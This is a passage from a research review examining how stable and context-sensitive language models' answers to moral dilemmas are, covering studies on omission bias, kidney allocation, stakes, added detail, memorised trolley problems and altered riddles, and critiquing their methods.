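Here σ is the function that turns log-odds into a probability. We can read θ as the model's underlying lean on the dilemma and *m* as the push from the framing, whose direction depends on how the question is put. A smaller *s* moves the probability closer to 0 or 1. Take two models with the invented values θ = 0.3 and *m* = 0.5. If *s* is 1 for the first model, its probability of giving a particular verdict is 69% under one framing and 45% under the other. If *s* is 0.1 for the second, the probabilities are more than 99.9% and 12%. The second model would therefore almost always give that verdict under the first framing and usually give the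 opposite one under the second, while the first model would waver under both.

If Huang is right, the "no" bias is weak evidence that models judge badly. But it doesn't support the uncertainty view either, because the flips would come from the answer format, which had little effect on people in the same experiments.

A later benchmark paper, *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026), tested omission bias on a larger scale, without human participants. It took ambiguous dilemmas from Scherrer and colleagues and used GPT-5 to write two versions of each. In one dilemma, a driver has badly injured a deer. In the first version, a friend is waiting to be told whether to put it down. In the second, the friend will put it down unless the driver objects. Anyone with a settled view about the deer should answer "yes" to one question and "no" to the other, because answering "no" to both leaves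 the deer alive in the first version and dead in the second.

Of the 218 dilemmas in the benchmark, the share that got two "no" answers ranged from 6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55% for Gemma 3 12B. Larger models had lower rates than smaller ones from the same family, such as 11% for Llama 3.1 70B and 49% for the 8B version. On average, the eight models gave two "no" answers to 30% of the dilemmas and two "yes" answers to about 6%. An undecided model that answered at random would give two "no" answers and two "yes" answers equally often, so indecision alone can't explain the results.

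However, the benchmark can't separate omission bias from the "no" bias, because "no" always means doing nothing. To distinguish them, researchers would also need to ask questions where "yes" means doing nothing, such as "Will you let your friend go ahead?"

One of the benchmark's results does fit the uncertainty view. Lee and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini answer each dilemma as five kinds of moral philosopher, and kept the dilemmas on which at least two of them consistently favored opposite outcomes. Models gave two "no" answers on 30% of these dilemmas, but on only about 12% of a sample of the rejected ones. However, a constant bias towards "no" would also change more answers on close questions, and GPT-4.1 mini's answers as five philosophers are a poor substitute for asking people.

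### Choosing between two kidney patients

*Who Gets the Kidney?*, the study mentioned earlier, compares models with people more directly. John Dickerson, Hadi Hosseini, Samarth Khanna and Leona Pierce gave nine models 14 choices between patients who differed in age, drinking habits or number of dependents. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, which newer models have since overtaken. Each model answered the full set 60 times at temperature 1, in the same order as the human participants.

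People chose the less popular patient 17.3% of the time. The models departed from their own usual choice much less often, ranging from 0.2% of the time for Llama 3.3 70B to 6.2% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The main table omits Gemini 1.5 Pro, whose results in the appendix imply a rate of 6% to 7%. The models agreed with people on the clear cases, but on several of the contested cases that Boerstler and colleagues had used, most models preferred the patient whom most people had rejected.

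In another experiment, people and models could also choose to flip a coin. The models rarely did. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the coin most often of the models, but still much less often than people. Replacing the coin with statements such as "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference overall.

This may be only weak evidence against the uncertainty view, even though models that recognized a close call might be expected to choose a coin flip. People's coin flips don't track close calls very well. They were spread fairly evenly over the scenarios, including those where the patients differed in only one respect. In Penn State's account of *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Hosseini suggests that people may choose indecision because they don't want to accept responsibility for the outcome. Models could lack that reluctance and still recognize that a choice was close.

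A model can also answer consistently without choosing a side. When the researchers removed the earlier questions and answers from the conversation, Gemini 1.5 Pro chose the coin flip every time in two scenarios where the patients differed only in how much they drank. It may have treated drinking as irrelevant to who deserves a kidney. Normalized entropy would be zero in those scenarios, even though the model declined to choose between the patients.

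The models were also unsure in ways that repeating the same prompt barely revealed. When the researchers described Patient B before Patient A, Claude 3.5 Haiku's preferred patient changed in 5 of the 14 scenarios (36%). Reordering the scenarios changed Gemini 2.0 Flash's preference in 43%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's preferences never changed in any of these tests. Most of the changes involved patients with different numbers of dependents, so the uncertainty was mostly about that kind of choice.

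The temperature results probably contain an error. In two scenarios, six models almost completely reversed their choices when the temperature was 0 instead of 1, and at least five of them did not return to their original choice at a temperature of 2. Temperature alone is unlikely to affect so many models this way in the same two scenarios. Swapping the two rows of results would remove the reversals, so the researchers may have mislabeled the rows. If so, temperature mattered even less than the paper reports.

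### Matching a model to a person

The 17.3% figure comes from a crowd, so it combines disagreement between people with each person's own wavering. Boerstler and colleagues' data separate the two. On one contested case, answers split 53% to 47%, so two people chosen at random would disagree about half the time, but a person answering twice would change their answer only about 19% of the time. Most of the variation in the crowd came from disagreement between people who were each fairly consistent.

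Repeated runs of one model are better compared with one person answering repeatedly than with a crowd. Over all six repeated cases in that study, people departed from their own usual choice 6.9% of the time, which is close to the rates for Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro and well below the crowd's 17.3%. The scenarios were different, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but much of the apparent difference in consistency between people and models probably comes from comparing a crowd with a single model. Most of the other models still look steadier than a typical person.

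The same problem affects Takemoto's conclusion that models are more uncompromising than people when choosing whom a self-driving car should spare. A crowd's preferences will look mild if its members hold firm but opposing views. Oh and Demberg reject such comparisons because option labels affect the models' answers, which is a separate problem.

Even comparing one person with one model is imperfect. People may remember their earlier answers and repeat them, which is why Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong changed the characters' names between the first two rounds. A model doesn't remember its other runs, although in the kidney study it could see its earlier answers within a run. People also return in a different mood after a week of other experiences, whereas a model receives exactly the same text. A model's temperature setting also has no human equivalent.

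Shuffling the layout for both people and models would remove one of these differences. Boerstler and colleagues shuffled it for people, who still made their usual choice 86% to 88% of the time on contested cases. The kidney study kept the layout fixed across its 60 runs for each model. Claude 3.5 Haiku was about as steady as a person under those easier conditions, but its preferences changed in over a third of the scenarios when the patients swapped places.

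A better test would compare people and models question by question. Researchers could ask the same people about a set of dilemmas several times, give models the same shuffled versions, and check whether the dilemmas with the most human reversals also produce the most flips above each model's noise floor. None of the comparisons described here does this. They show that models, like people, give steady answers in clear kidney cases, and that switching between "yes" and "no" wording changes models' answers in a way it doesn't change people's. They don't yet show whether, in contested cases, models change their answers on the same choices as people who have thought about them.

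## Stakes, subject matter and morally relevant detail

In the kidney studies, people and models gave firm answers to some life-and-death choices and wavered over others, so high stakes alone don't make an answer stable. They could still help, and ideally a model would be surer that it shouldn't poison a colleague than that it shouldn't cancel a coffee date. Researchers have tested the effect of stakes much less well than they have tested whether models change their answers when a change in the morally relevant facts means they should.

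### Three meanings of high stakes

A choice can have high stakes because it affects many people, because it affects someone seriously, or because a wrong answer would lead to a much worse outcome than the right one. Choosing between two kidney patients with nearly equal prospects is grave because one of them will go without a transplant, but picking the slightly worse option makes the outcome only slightly worse. Deciding whether to warn a neighbor about a gas leak affects few people, but the wrong answer could be fatal.

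On the uncertainty view, firmness should depend mainly on how much worse the wrong option is than the right one. That difference can be small even when both options are terrible. A careful adviser also has reason to be more cautious as mistakes become more serious, like the doctor who prescribes the safe drug, so graver questions might deserve more hedging.

In real dilemmas, different features of the stakes usually vary together. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) defines severity as the seriousness of what is at stake for the people involved, regardless of who is at fault. Its researchers had a model rate the severity of 135 everyday dilemmas. They first tried rating other features too, such as whether the harm was reversible, but dropped them because they mostly rose and fell with severity.

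### Making the same case graver

The most direct test of severity is *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026), which asked six models whether a witness should report a crime. The models included Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, all since replaced. Each crime had four levels of severity. The mildest fraud, for example, was padding a travel expense by $20, and the worst was padding a department's budget by $20,000 with fabricated paperwork. The culprit was a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative.

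All six models favored reporting more often as the crime became more serious, and less often as the culprit became closer to the witness. The size of these effects depended on the question. When asked whether reporting was right, every model answered yes more than 90% of the time in at least half of the 16 combinations of severity and closeness. When asked whether people do report, the models answered yes only about 50% of the time on average.

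This shows that the models respond to severity, but not that severity makes their answers firmer. A larger fraud adds reasons to report without adding reasons to stay silent, so the more serious cases are also more one-sided. The study also didn't measure how often a model changed its answer to the same case.

*Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026) raised the stakes against the answer models usually gave. In one dilemma, a manager praises the user for a teammate's analysis, and correcting the mistake would cost the user a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000. The study tested Gemini 3 Flash and several smaller open models from the Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Olmo 3 families. When they had to answer immediately, the models favored honesty about 80% of the time, but the probability of an honest answer tended to fall as the potential loss rose. Higher stakes thus pushed models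 towards their usual answer in the crime study and away from it here, as one would expect if stakes affect answers by changing the balance of reasons.

Yuan and colleagues did measure flips, but their main results group them by answer instead of by price. Dishonest answers flipped much more often than honest ones when they reworded the question or ran it again. They conclude that dishonesty is an inherently unstable state for these models. The reruns are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because rarer answers tend to flip more often anyway, as with the Reddit verdicts. If 80% of answers are honest and equal numbers change in each direction, dishonest answers will flip four times as often. The researchers also found the asymmetry when they added noise to the models' internal activity. None of these results show whether models answer a $100,000 dilemma more consistently than a $1,000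 one.

Models also respond to the number of people affected. In Blandfort and colleagues' life-or-death task, they usually saved the larger group. This again shows which option they chose, not how firmly they chose it.

### Subject matter and the word "not"

If graver subjects produced firmer answers, medical and military dilemmas should be among the most stable. Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, provide one of the few comparisons by subject. They gave 16 models 14 dilemmas, two from each of seven fields, and asked whether the model agreed or disagreed with a proposal. In one dilemma, a repairman can't afford surgery that might prevent his daughter's permanent disability, and he has just worked in a store that would be easy to rob. The proposal took four forms:

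- He should rob the store.
- He should not rob the store.
- He should save his daughter even if it means he must rob the store.
- He should not save his daughter if it means he must rob the store.

The study counts agreeing with a positive proposal, or disagreeing with a negative one, as endorsing the robbery. Its *Negation Sensitivity Index* is the gap between the highest and lowest rates of endorsement:

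$$\text{NSI} = \max_f P_f - \min_f P_f$$

Here $P_f$ is the share of answers that endorse the action under wording $f$. For the eight American commercial models taken together, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the four rates in the robbery case were 40%, 98%, 44% and 0%. The index is therefore 0.98, close to its maximum of 1.

These models probably did not approve of the robbery 98% of the time. The 0% means they always agreed that the father should not save his daughter if it meant robbing the store. The 98% means they nearly always disagreed with "He should not rob the store". The prompt didn't define agreement, so a model may have written "disagree" to express disapproval of robbery. A general tendency to give negative answers, like the one Cheung and colleagues found, would have the same effect.

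Elkins and Chun checked their measure by having people code 198 responses. Of the 102 that the measure had counted as endorsements, 39 (38%) did not endorse the action, and 25 of those opposed it. The errors were most common among the four small open models, whose apparent swings were also the largest. The index is therefore better evidence of inconsistent answers than of changing moral views.

| Subject | Actions the models judged | Average index |
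|---|---|---|
| Finance | Robbing a store to pay for surgery; withholding taxes in protest | 0.65 |
| Military | Firing on a building that holds terrorists and probably civilians; using an illegal interrogation technique | 0.63 |
| Business | Cutting safety budgets to save jobs; taking a job in weapons manufacturing | 0.63 |
| Law | Planting evidence; refusing to enforce a ban on feeding homeless people | 0.45 |
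| Science | Enhancing data to win funding; withholding news of an environmental threat | 0.38 |
| Education | Cheating to keep a scholarship; passing a failing student | 0.37 |
| Medicine | Choosing who gets the only dose of a drug; breaking confidentiality to report a threat | 0.36 |

The seriousness of the stakes doesn't explain this order. Lives are at stake in both the medical and the military dilemmas, which are near opposite ends of the table. A dilemma about a student cheating in an exam scores about the same as one about a doctor deciding who gets a life-saving drug. Elkins and Chun suggest that medicine's established principles and large professional literature may keep the models' answers stable. But the laws of war are also well documented, and the military dilemmas still had a high index. With only two dilemmas per subject, one badly worded case can account for half of an average,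 and the researchers treat the differences as exploratory.

### Why grave cases are hard to compare

Serious dilemmas differ from minor ones in at least three other ways that could make answers firmer. They are often more one-sided, as in the reporting study. People have written more about killing and torture than about most workplace disputes, so a model that relies on resemblance has more text to draw on. Developers also train models to be especially careful about serious harm.

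*CORDA* (2026) told ten models which moral priorities to follow. The models often ignored an instruction to minimize total harm when following it meant directly causing harm, especially in medical dilemmas. According to the paper, safety training has taught models which outputs earn low scores, and this overrides the stated priorities. If so, a model could give the same answer to a grave dilemma every time, even when the considerations are closely balanced.

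These possibilities correspond roughly to the uncertainty, pattern-matching and accommodation views, so firm answers to grave questions wouldn't show which view is right. A better experiment would raise the stakes on both sides together. For example, reporting a $20 fraud might get a colleague reprimanded, while reporting a $20,000 fraud might send them to prison. Researchers would adjust the details until people were equally divided over both versions, then compare how often the same rewording flipped each verdict, after allowing for the noise floor. None of the studies above does this, so the effect of stakes on firmness is poorly established.

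### Adding consequences, suffering and family ties

There is more evidence on whether models change their answers when the facts of a dilemma change. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) built a dataset called *Contextual MoralChoice* from the ambiguous dilemmas of Scherrer and colleagues. They kept dilemmas in which exactly one of the two options breaks a moral rule, such as "Do not kill" or "Do not deceive", and used GPT-4o to write up to three variations of each. After manual review, the dataset had 302 original dilemmas, 269 variations that spell out the benefits of breaking the rule, 138 that describe suffering vividly, and 178 in which the person who would benefit is a relative or friend.

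In one dilemma, a gang has kidnapped a group of hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader. The first variation adds that killing the leader could prevent innocent deaths and further crimes. The second adds a recording of the hostages' terrified screams. The third changes the hostages to "your family".

The researchers tested 22 models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, which newer models have since replaced. Each model answered every version 60 times, spread over the same six question forms that Scherrer and colleagues had used. The *contextual preference shift* is the resulting change in the probability of breaking the rule:

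$$\text{CPS}^{(v)}(x) = p(a^* \mid v(x)) - p(a^* \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the original dilemma, $v(x)$ is the variation, and $a^*$ is the option that breaks the rule. In an invented example, a model chooses to kill the gang leader in 15 of 60 answers to the original dilemma and in 21 of 60 when the hostages are its user's family. The shift is 0.35 − 0.25, or 10 percentage points, and the model still usually refuses to kill. If the counts had been 27 and 33, the shift would also be 10 points, but the majority answer would have changed from refusing to killing.

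Nearly all the models moved towards breaking the rule, mostly by an average of 5 to 15 percentage points. The table gives the average shifts for the six rules with at least five dilemmas of each kind.

| Rule | Consequences | Suffering | Family ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not kill | 10.1 | 4.7 | 4.1 |
| Do not disable | 13.9 | 7.8 | 3.9 |
| Do not deprive of freedom | 9.6 | 9.0 | 8.4 |
| Do not break the law | 10.5 | 7.3 | 4.5 |
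| Do not deceive | 5.8 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| Do your duty | 7.9 | 8.5 | 6.2 |

Models didn't consistently hold to the rule against killing more firmly than to the other rules. Descriptions of suffering changed their answers least on killing, but added consequences changed their answers almost twice as much on killing as on deception. Small shifts can also be misleading, because when a model's probability of choosing to kill is close to zero in the original dilemmas, even a strong influence changes it little.

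### Were the added details relevant?

Some of these shifts are probably appropriate. Preventing further crimes is an additional reason to kill the gang leader, and many people think we owe more to our families than to strangers. The recorded screams are harder to assess. Anyone would expect hostages to be terrified, so the recording may make the case more vivid without adding a reason. But it also confirms that they are suffering now, which the original case leaves open.

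Sauter and Schirmer describe the models' sensitivity as "pattern-based mimicry", partly because models overreacted to some cues and ignored others that influenced people. Their experiment can't establish this because it has no control in which the added detail is irrelevant, and every variation favors breaking the rule. A model would show the same shifts if it weighed the new reasons properly, if it reacted to emotional vocabulary, or if it inferred from the extra detail that the user wanted permission. Adding details that favor keeping the rule, such as the gang leader's young children, or neutral details of the same length would help separate these explanations.

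Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) show what such a control could look like in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*. They asked eight models to list the morally relevant features of 1,000 cases, then added irrelevant details, unrelated stories or old chat messages. The number of features the models listed often changed, but their content stayed much the same. This is some evidence that extra text doesn't always distract a model from what matters. However, the study didn't measure whether the added text changed how the models weighed those features in their verdicts.

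### What moves people and what moves models

Sauter and Schirmer also gave 20 of the dilemmas to 132 people, each of whom saw only one version of a given dilemma. Family ties increased people's willingness to break the rule by 12.2 percentage points, suffering by 10.5 and consequences by 8.3. Most models showed the opposite order, responding most to consequences, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded more to suffering and family ties.

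It is uncertain whether family ties or consequences have the larger effect on people, because the 95% confidence intervals overlap heavily, at 5 to 19 points for family ties and 4 to 13 for consequences. Participants were also told to answer by first intuition, which may have favored emotion over calculation. They were mostly young Europeans, so other groups might respond differently.

How much a dilemma moved people generally correlated only weakly with how much it moved models. For GPT-5.1, the correlations ranged from 0.03 to 0.11. But each version of a dilemma received only about 33 human answers, so the standard error of a single human shift is roughly 12 points, as large as the average effect. This noise would keep the correlations low even for a model that responded exactly as people do.

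Vivid descriptions of agony made people more willing to help someone die, but most models barely changed their answers, which Sauter and Schirmer attribute to safety training. Models also barely changed their answers when a dilemma contained an explicit command, such as a military order to stand down while civilians were in danger, although the same details had a large effect on people. The accommodation view can explain this if training to follow a user's instructions also makes models defer to orders within a story. But in a dilemma about banning a controversial user from a social media platform, some models reversed their answers when the prompt spelled out the harm a ban would prevent, while people shifted only moderately.

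### Firm models and firm dilemmas

Sauter and Schirmer conclude that sensitivity to context is independent of a model's initial preference. They compared each model's average probability of breaking the rule before and after the added detail, then fitted a line to the results for the 22 models. A slope of 1 would mean that models shifted by the same amount whatever their starting probability. The slopes were 1.07 for consequences, 0.87 for suffering and 0.89 for family ties, and none differed significantly from 1.

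This analysis compares models with each other, so it can't show which dilemmas get firm answers. Suppose a model breaks the rule 5% of the time on eight dilemmas and 50% of the time on two. Added detail raises the rate on those two to 100% and doesn't change the other eight, so the model's average rises from 14% to 24%. A second model could start with the same average and rise by ten points on every dilemma. Both models would appear at the same point on the graph, although the first changed its answers only on the two dilemmas where it had been undecided.

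Even if the claim is only about models, it is uncertain whether the size of a shift is independent of where a model starts. The confidence interval for suffering includes slopes as low as 0.72. At that slope, a model that started at 50% would shift seven points less than one that started at 25%, and that difference is about as large as the average shift for suffering.

Models with more near-ties, meaning dilemmas on which they broke the rule 40% to 60% of the time, generally flipped more often. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1 had few near-ties but still flipped often, so relevant detail can apparently overturn preferences that weren't close to even. This is limited evidence, because a dilemma at 35% doesn't count as a near-tie, but a shift of 16 points would flip it. Plotting the shift against the initial preference for each dilemma would test this more directly.

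The researchers also controlled the shifts inside one small model, Llama 3.1 8B. They recorded how its internal activity differed between the original dilemmas and the variations, then added or subtracted the average difference while it answered. Subtracting it removed the shift and adding it made the shift larger, though the intervention lowered scores on general tests by one to three percentage points. A developer might use this method to make a legal assistant less responsive to emotional appeals. The result doesn't show whether the model treats suffering as a reason, since a response to emotional wording alone could be controlled in the same way.

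## Familiar and unfamiliar dilemmas

Sauter and Schirmer left trolley and lifeboat problems out of their study because people have discussed them so widely online that they probably appear in models' training data. If a model answers the trolley problem the same way every time, it may be reasoning about the case or repeating an answer that was common in its training data.

### How a remembered answer comes to look firm

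Training adjusts a model so that it gives more probability to whatever comes next in its training text. If discussions of the trolley problem usually say that most people would pull the lever, each discussion that says so raises the score for "pull" a little further above the score for "don't pull". Eventually the model answers "pull" on nearly every run, and its normalized entropy is close to zero. It can do this without having learned that five deaths are worse than one. The answer will probably also stay the same when the problem is paraphrased, because the training text contains many different wordings of it.

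This makes a steady answer to a famous dilemma weak evidence of understanding, and it can even be slight evidence against understanding. In a hypothetical example, a model working from memory gives the standard answer to 99% of rewordings, while a model that weighs the deaths gives it to 90%. The first model is slightly more likely to give the standard answer, but the second is ten times as likely to depart from it. However, a model that neither remembered the case nor understood it might waver most of all, so wavering isn't a good sign in itself.

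Models don't necessarily remember a single answer to a famous dilemma. Philosophers have argued both sides of the footbridge case for decades, and Madur's five models disagreed on variants of it, among other scenarios. In Himmelreich's tests, OpenAI's o3-mini favored pushing the man 2% of the time under the original prompt and 71% when the prompt described the scenario. Refusals explain some of that gap, because OpenAI's reasoning models often declined to answer the original prompt.

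### A trolley heading for five dummies

Changing a famous dilemma so that its standard answer no longer fits tests a model better than repeating the original. Suppose a runaway trolley is heading for five crash-test dummies, and pulling a lever would divert it onto a side track, where it would kill a person. The wording is almost the same as in the classic problem, but pulling the lever now kills someone and saves nobody.

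If the uncertainty view is right, a model should refuse to pull the lever, and more firmly than it gives any answer to the original dilemma, because there is no important reason to pull it. Under the pattern-matching view, the model will sometimes pull the lever, perhaps saying that this saves five lives. It should make this mistake less often when the same facts appear in a setting that nobody has written about.

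The accommodation view also predicts a refusal, since hardly anyone asking would want a person killed to protect some dummies. But a model might treat "dummies" as a mistake and answer the question the user seemed to intend. Adding a sentence to the prompt to confirm that the dummies are intentional would rule out that explanation, so any mistakes that persisted would favor the pattern-matching view.

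The altered case must also be new to the model. *Pull or Not to Pull?* (2025) gave leading models many trolley variants, including one with five lobsters on the track, alongside the results of public votes. Some variants had received more than eight million votes, so they may be nearly as familiar to models as the original.

### Thirty scenarios with a few words changed

Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, took 30 short descriptions of good and bad acts from published psychology studies and changed their meaning by altering a few words, sometimes only a single letter. For example, cutting off an elder's beard "to shame him" became cutting it off "to shave him". They asked 374 Americans to rate either the original or the reworded acts from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical). Four models rated both versions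 ten times. One of them, Centaur, is Llama 3.1 70B further trained on about 10 million responses from psychology experiments.

| | Correlation with people, original acts | Correlation with people, reworded acts | The same, had the model kept its original ratings | Average change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.42 |
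| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 1.25 |
| People | – | – | – | 2.20 |

The match on the original acts is less impressive than it looks, because people rated 16 of them as clearly good, 14 as clearly bad and none in between. A rater who gave one score to every good act and another to every bad one would also reach a correlation of 0.99. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) reports a similar problem in research by Matthew Grizzard's team. ChatGPT's ratings correlated highly with those of 940 people but differed clearly from them in 52 of 60 situations.

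The results for the reworded acts are more informative. GPT-4o-mini would have matched people's ratings almost as well if it had simply repeated its ratings of the original acts, and GPT-3.5 Turbo would have matched them slightly better. GPT-4o-mini changed its rating by more than one point on only four of the 30 acts. It gave nearly the same high score to campaigning for the release of "rightfully" convicted prisoners as to campaigning for "wrongfully" convicted ones, whereas people's average rating fell from 2.6 to −1.35. It also rated running on the course during a marathon to win at −3.9, slightly lower than taking a shortcut. The models probably didn't treat the changes as typos, because their instructions included a warning that surprising words were deliberate.

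However, many of the new acts were bizarre as well as unfamiliar. In one, someone closes the elevator door before "an elderly mosquito" can get in. People disagreed more about the reworded acts than about the originals in 28 of the 30 cases, and the average standard deviation of their ratings rose from about 1.6 to 2.2. They even disagreed about the innocent marathon runner, so some people may have misread that sentence too. Unclear acts make it harder for any rater to match the average, but they don't explain why GPT-4o-mini's ratings barely changed. The evidence against Llama and Centaur is weaker, since their ratings changed more and the correlations between their two sets of ratings were not significantly higher than people's. Newer models have replaced all four.

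### Riddles without the trick

Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) dealt with the problem of difficulty in *The Riddle Riddle* by removing the trick from 30 popular riddles, which made the altered versions easier for people than the originals. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, which is possible because Friday is the name of his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, and the answer is simply that Monday comes three days after Friday.

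With extended reasoning switched off, nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved 84.9% of the original riddles but only 50.7% of the altered versions. A hundred people solved 50.5% of the originals and 80.5% of the altered versions. About nine in ten of the models' mistakes on the altered riddles came from looking for a trick that wasn't there. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost much less accuracy than the others, so the weakness varies between models. All three models named here now have successors.

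The researchers also measured memorization directly, by giving each model the first 40% of a riddle and asking for the rest. The better a model had memorized a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original (odds ratio 1.43) and the less likely it was to solve the altered version (0.76). A riddle's general difficulty would not produce opposite effects, so this is good evidence that memorization interfered with solving the altered version.

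A defender of the accommodation view could reply that "How is this possible?" suggests something puzzling needs explaining, so a model might offer a clever answer because the user seems to want one. That impression would be stronger for better-known riddles. People who read the same question usually answered it literally, but the researchers had excluded answers from those who already knew the riddle. People who know an original can make the same kind of mistake as the models. For example, many answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although the ark was Noah's. A fairer comparison would use people who know the riddles as well as the models do.

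Working out when a cowboy leaves town involves no moral judgment. The closest equivalent for moral questions is a 2025 paper by Shelly Soffer and colleagues, *Pitfalls of Large Language Models in Medical Ethics Reasoning*. They altered puzzles and familiar medical dilemmas, then asked seven models each question ten times. The models often gave the "expected" answer instead of adapting to the case, they report in a passage quoted by Mind Matters (2025). Soffer told Mount Sinai that simple changes to familiar cases had exposed "blind spots that clinicians can't afford". The study shows that the problem can affect moral advice, but because it combined puzzles with dilemmas, it is harder to tell how common the problem is in ethics.

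### An invented rule at a summer camp

*When to Make Exceptions* (Jin, Levine and colleagues, 2022) presents 148 cases in which someone might justifiably break one of three rules. Two of the rules are familiar: don't cut in line, and don't interfere with other people's property. The researchers invented the third, which bans children at a summer camp from cannonballing into the pool because the splash would ruin nearby artwork or the noise would distract the art class. If familiarity were all that mattered, a model should handle the first two rules better than the third.

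People distinguished quite sharply between good and bad exceptions. About 88% would let a diabetic who urgently needs sugar skip the line at a deli, but only 5% would let a traveler skip an airport line for a flight leaving in three hours. InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, predicted the majority's verdict in 64% of cases, compared with the 61% it would have scored by always answering "no". Nearly all its mistakes came from answering "no" when most people accepted the exception. In 79% of its explanations, it quoted the rule without mentioning the new circumstances.

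Yet the model did no worse on the invented rule. Its F1 score, which combines two kinds of error, was 50 for the invented pool rule and 42 for the line rule, although half the exceptions in each set were acceptable. This counts against a simple link between familiarity and success. It is not strong evidence against pattern matching, because a model can habitually uphold rules without remembering any particular one.

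Jin and colleagues also tested a prompt that led the model through the purpose of the rule and the costs and benefits of breaking it. The score rose to 62 on the cases about cutting in line but only to 54 on the pool cases. The model may have known more about what lines are for, or the pool cases may have been harder. InstructGPT is far too old to indicate how current models would do, but the design is still useful because it varies the circumstances while keeping the rule fixed.

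### Finding the facts that matter

Familiar dilemmas also make the relevant facts easy to find. Kilov and colleagues describe how writers *pre-highlight* these facts by leaving out irrelevant details, choosing loaded verbs such as "steal" or "lie", and ending with an explicit choice. A model can then discuss the right considerations without having to pick them out itself, as it would have to in everyday situations.

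Their first experiment used 12 published vignettes. Models and people had to list the morally relevant features of each, weigh them, give reasons, reach a judgment and say what else they would need to know. Another 590 people then compared the responses in pairs, with no answer key. For the second experiment, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite 12 stories from an unpublished collection without morally loaded language, so that the relevant facts were mixed with irrelevant ones. A new group of 586 people judged the responses, which now included some from professional philosophers.

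In the first experiment, which used published vignettes, four of the six models identified relevant features better than people did, and none did worse. In the second, which used new vignettes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 did significantly worse than people, while GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and o1 did not differ significantly from them. Converted from log-odds, the estimates imply that Claude's list of features would beat the human one about 53% of the time on the published vignettes and 41% on the new ones. All six models have since been replaced.

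The fall was limited to the early steps. On the new stories, no model did significantly worse than people at giving reasons or forming a clear conclusion. The experiment also used a new set of human responses, and the researchers had picked the best available one for each story, so some of the apparent fall could be because the second set of human responses was better. Professional philosophers didn't outperform the other people, so the judges may not have been rewarding expertise.

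Unlike the old stories, the new ones were unpublished, lacked loaded language and contained distracting detail, so the result can't be attributed to novelty alone. In the later study by Kilov, Guyot and colleagues, irrelevant text left the content of models' lists largely unchanged, which suggests that distracting detail alone may not hinder models much.

A model may also know that a feature matters without mentioning it. Zhu and Lazar re-examined a benchmark in which models' open-ended analyses of moral dilemmas covered only about 60% to 75% of the points on checklists written by philosophers. When they asked models to write the checklists themselves, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro covered 84% to 89%. This is a good reason not to treat every omission as ignorance. But the very small Llama 3.2 3B covered 81%, and Llama 3.1 8B covered more than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Either small models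 know almost as much about moral considerations as large ones do, or a long list of standard considerations is enough to score well. Writing a checklist also depends more on recalling what usually matters than on noticing what matters in an unusual case.

### Separating novelty from difficulty

A new case can be harder, less clear or less natural than the famous one it replaces, and any of these differences could make a model's answers worse. A pair of cases in Stanford University's lecture notes *Moral evaluations* illustrates the problem. A man who doesn't know he is infertile wants a child with his wife. In one version, his father insists on sleeping with her and keeping it secret. In the other, his father donates sperm through a licensed clinic with everyone's consent. The cases differ in secrecy, consent and method, and a model might identify the acceptable one from the word "licensed"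 alone.

A cleaner test would tell each story in both a famous setting and an obscure one.

| | Famous setting | Obscure setting |
|---|---|---|
| Trade-off intact | A trolley is heading for five people; a lever would send it towards one person | A loose barge is drifting towards five swimmers; opening a sluice would send it towards one swimmer |
| Trade-off removed | A trolley is heading for five dummies; a lever would send it towards one person | A loose barge is drifting towards five buoys; opening a sluice would send it towards one swimmer |

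Suppose a model wrongly diverts the trolley from the dummies in 20% of runs and the barge from the buoys in 5%. If people find the two cases equally easy and natural, the 15-point difference is probably due to the fame of the trolley problem. If the model makes the mistake in 20% of runs in both cases, fame is not the cause.

The researchers would have to keep the length, numbers, order of options, answer format and narrator the same across all four cells. The narrator matters because retelling a story from another point of view can itself change verdicts. Repeated runs would show how much the answers in each cell vary by chance, and a completion test like the one for the riddles would check that the model had memorized the trolley problem but not the barge problem. The researchers should also ask afterwards what the trolley was about to hit, to distinguish models that misread the case and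 answer "five people" from models that answer "five dummies" but pulled the lever anyway, failing to use a fact they had taken in.

Researchers would need to keep unfamiliar dilemmas offline until they had finished testing models on them. Danilevsky, a researcher, told IBM that trick questions that had gone viral for fooling chatbots no longer worked because they were on Reddit and models had learned them. Even the dilemmas that Sauter and Schirmer adapted because they were novel had been public since 2023, two years before some of the tested models came out.

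## Pushback, stated opinions and the order of a conversation

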